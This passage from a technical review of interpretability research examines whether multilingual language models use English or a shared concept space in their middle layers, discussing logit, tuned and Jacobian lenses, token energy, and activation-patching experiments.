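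Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the translation experiment but scored whole words, because words such as "organ" and "organizer" may share a first token. They used 256 pairs of concepts with human translations to test 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. For most language pairs, the model translated the averaged concept at least as accurately as the original word, so the finding does not depend on first-token scoring.

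The improvement does not always mean better translation. The model translated the French "avocat" as "avocado" before patching and as "attorney" afterwards, which was the answer the dataset expected. Both are correct, but averaging over languages favours the sense that most of them share. In another case, the model copied the French word "tour" before patching and wrote "tower" afterwards. Dumas and colleagues did not analyse individual answers in this way, so some of their gain may have the same causes.

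Averaging also cannot show whether the shared representation is neutral or English. If the model turned every source word into the English "book", the average of five such hidden states would still represent "book", and the experiment would succeed just as well.

As a control in *When Meanings Meet*, Körner and colleagues compared hidden states averaged over non-English languages with hidden states from a prompt that repeats English words. When the output was English, the English hidden states worked best early in training. When it was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the non-English averages and sometimes worse. If the representation were purely English, the English hidden states should not do worse. But they came from a single pair of languages, while the others were averaged over many, which may have removed noise, so the control is only modest evidence against an English representation.

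### How much of a hidden state the lens can read

Wendler and colleagues based their concept-space account on a measurement of the hidden state's direction relative to the rows of the unembedding matrix. Any part of the hidden state at right angles to all of these rows would add nothing to any token's score. Later layers could still use that part, but the logit lens would not detect it.

In Llama 2, no direction is completely hidden from the lens, because the rows together span the whole space. But they are spread unevenly, with a quarter of their principal components (the directions in which they vary most) accounting for half of the variance. To measure how well a hidden state h lines up with the rows, Wendler and colleagues defined its token energy E(h):

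E(h)² = [(1/V) Σ_t cos²(u_t, h)] / [(1/V²) Σ_s Σ_t cos²(u_s, u_t)]

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and the V token rows, and the denominator is the same average for pairs of token rows. A token energy of 100% means the hidden state is as closely aligned with the vocabulary as a typical token is.

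When Llama 2 70B translated into Chinese, the token energy stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30% as Chinese overtook English. The formula gives the square of the token energy, so 20% means that the average squared cosine is only 4% of the value for tokens. Most of the middle-layer hidden state therefore has little effect on the lens's output.

English can still dominate the lens's output even if it accounts for very little of the hidden state. After normalisation, a hidden state in this model has a length of about 90, and the average token row has a length of 1.52. Suppose the hidden state has a cosine of 0.10 with the row for "flower" and 0.05 with the row for 花. The scores are then about 13.7 and 6.8, which makes "flower" more than 900 times as probable as 花, although only 1% of the hidden state's squared length lies along the row for "flower".

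The rest probably includes the context and the output language. This would fit the patching results, in which the hidden state encoded the output language well before the lens showed a word in that language.

Token energy requires no word list or decision about which tokens count as English. It still depends on the vocabulary, because it averages over all V tokens, and few of Llama 2's tokens are Chinese. A hidden state close to Chinese tokens might therefore get a low value. But the energy was low while the English word was more probable and rose when the Chinese word became more probable, which is the opposite of what this bias would produce.

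The 20% is harder to interpret on its own, because the token rows are unevenly spread and even a vector in a random direction would score below 100%. Comparing the middle-layer vectors with random ones would show how far the middle-layer vectors point away from the vocabulary.

### Comparing hidden states with each other

Unlike token energy, Bayazit and colleagues' method assigns a language to a hidden state, and it does so without decoding any tokens. For each layer, they collected hidden states from sentences in several languages and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each language's hidden states as a cloud of points. They could then calculate which cloud a new hidden state most probably belongs to.

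They tested this on exam questions in ten languages other than English. The method gave English much less probability than the logit lens did, and gave the language of the question more. The difference was especially large in the third quarter of the layers, and most pronounced in models of moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. They also followed two models through training, and the methods seldom agreed on the leading language at any stage.

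This does not show that the logit lens is wrong about English. The clouds come from hidden states that the model computed while reading each language, so the method is well suited to recognising the language of the input, whereas the lens is used to identify the language of the next word. A hidden state could resemble other hidden states from Turkish text and still be closest to an English token.

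The method is also not fully independent of the tokenizer. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the clouds may reflect script or tokenization as well as language. If the tokenizer splits one language mostly into byte tokens but keeps another as whole words, the hidden states for the two languages could differ for that reason alone. The results changed little between subjects such as science and the humanities, but the tokenizer stayed the same, so that comparison does not test its effect.

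### Scripts, function words and an English default

Qian and Scherrer used a broader lens count, totaling scripts, distinctive characters and English function words, which does not require a correct answer for each prompt. To check these readings, they patched hidden states from one translation prompt into another in Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and examined the complete translations.

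They started from sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the hidden state at the end of the successful prompt into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied a hidden state from a successful translation of a different sentence. If both copied states changed the output equally, the effect could not come from the sentence's content.

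In Gemma, copying had almost no effect before layer 15. A further test used cases where the successful translation was into English and the failing one was not. Each output was scored from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct English translation, and the gain was the increase in that score over the unaltered output. Between layers 15 and 16, the gain jumped from 8.0 to 28.5 points with the matching sentence and from 7.8 to 28.5 with the wrong one. Depending on the pair of directions, 68–94% of the outputs switched to English. Adding one fixed vector, the average difference between successful and failing prompts, had the same effect. At this depth, the copied hidden state carries an instruction to write English that does not depend on the sentence's meaning.

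The content became transferable one layer later. On a multiple-choice reading test, copying from the same question in a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from a different question gave 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

For most other target languages, the effect began at later layers. Switching Khmer output to Chinese worked in at most 44% of cases, and switching Nynorsk to Swedish in at most 12%. The table gives the layer at which each effect began.

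| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The lens totals for Gemma changed at nearly the same layers. When the target language was Nynorsk, the totals for Latin script and English function words rose from about layer 16. The totals for Cyrillic with Russian as the target, and for Chinese characters with Chinese as the target, rose only from layer 24. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers first default to English or another well-resourced language in Latin script, and shift to the target language later.

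The agreement is useful because the patching scores come from whole sentences, so missing tokens or shared prefixes in the lens's output cannot explain why the model starts writing English after the layer-16 hidden state is replaced.

The patching results do not fully support the word "default", however. The hidden states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. Their effect shows that the instruction to write English is available early, but not that it is also present when the model translates into Russian. The study's evidence for that is the function words in the lens's output, but some of these may come from the source text, because the published examples all translate from English. Repeating the lens count on translations from Chinese into Russian would rule this out.

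The rest of the failing prompt could also explain the late switch to other languages. Copying replaces one hidden state, but the prompt still contains five worked examples in its own target language. Later layers can attend to those examples and may restore that language. Qian and Scherrer warn that other positions could carry a signal that their test does not detect. Dumas and colleagues switched the output from Chinese to Italian at layer 12 of 32, which is consistent with an early stage for languages in Latin script but not with one reserved for English.

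### Why Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed as an improvement on the logit lens, passes a middle-layer hidden state through a trained map before decoding it:

P_j(t | h) = softmax(U · norm(A_j h + b_j))_t

U is the unembedding matrix. For each layer j, training adjusts the matrix A_j and vector b_j to bring that layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This corrects for differences between the coordinates of the middle and final layers, and usually makes the output easier to read.

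Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. Suppose the hidden state points toward "flower" in the middle layers whenever the model is about to write 花. The tuned lens would learn to turn "flower" into 花, so it would return Chinese at a layer where the hidden state was still closer to English. Training would therefore "optimize away" the signal they wanted to measure.

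The later comparison by Bayazit and colleagues supports the concern. On their exam questions, the tuned lens shifted probability from English to the language of the task. They suggest that the lens may partly replace the evidence in the middle layers with the final language.

But an unbiased correction could produce the same shift. If the plain logit lens is biased towards English because its coordinates do not fit the middle layers, a better map should reduce the measured bias. Since nobody can observe a latent language directly, the comparison cannot show how much of the shift is a correction and how much is an artefact of training.

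### One hidden state, two languages

He and colleagues tested how much a trained lens depends on the language of its training text. Their main experiments use the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here shows how a small change in a middle-layer hidden state would change the final one. The lens averages this matrix over a set of texts and uses the average to map middle-layer states to the final layer.

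He and colleagues fitted one such lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states from 80 prompts. The model, vocabulary and unembedding matrix were identical, so only the map could cause a difference.

One prompt stated in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and asked for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned 伦敦 (London). Both are single tokens, so word splitting did not cause this difference.

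Across the four layers of Qwen that He and colleagues tested, the two lenses ranked different tokens first on 51–80% of prompts. To see how often this changed the apparent language, they took the most frequent script across the layers for each prompt. On 39 of the 80 prompts, that script was Latin under the English lens and Chinese under the Chinese lens. This split was less frequent with lenses fitted on 300 texts. It did not occur on control prompts whose answer was a number or a name spelled the same in both languages.

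Ordinary variation between text samples does not explain the disagreement. In Mistral's Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens on 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer, while two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language did so on only 1–10%. Script does not explain the disagreement either, because English and German lenses disagreed on up to 87% of prompts in Qwen, even with words that look alike in the two languages left out.

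When the lenses produced different top tokens, those tokens often shared a meaning. He and colleagues broke the rows of the unembedding matrix into shared components, so that "London" and 伦敦 could have a component in common. The same component contributed most to both words' scores. This happened in 44% of the cases where the top tokens differed in Qwen, and in about 60% of such cases in Ministral. In these cases, the hidden state seems to supply much of the meaning, while the map helps determine which language's word ranks first. In the remaining cases, the lenses may have differed in more than language.

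The result weakens any claim that the middle layers have a single latent language. According to He and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues used a Jacobian lens to decode English words from a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the model computes in English. A lens fitted on Chinese text might have returned Chinese words from the same hidden states. Researchers who base a claim about latent language on a trained lens therefore need to report the text used to fit it. The claim is more convincing if lenses fitted on several languages give the same result.

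The plain logit lens is not fitted on any text, so the experiment does not directly challenge the English readings in Llama 2. But the plain lens also uses a map, one that leaves the hidden state unchanged, and this map may not treat all languages equally. English words score highest under it in Llama 2's middle layers. Researchers could use the original prompts and their single-token words to test whether English words would also score highest under a lens fitted on Chinese text.
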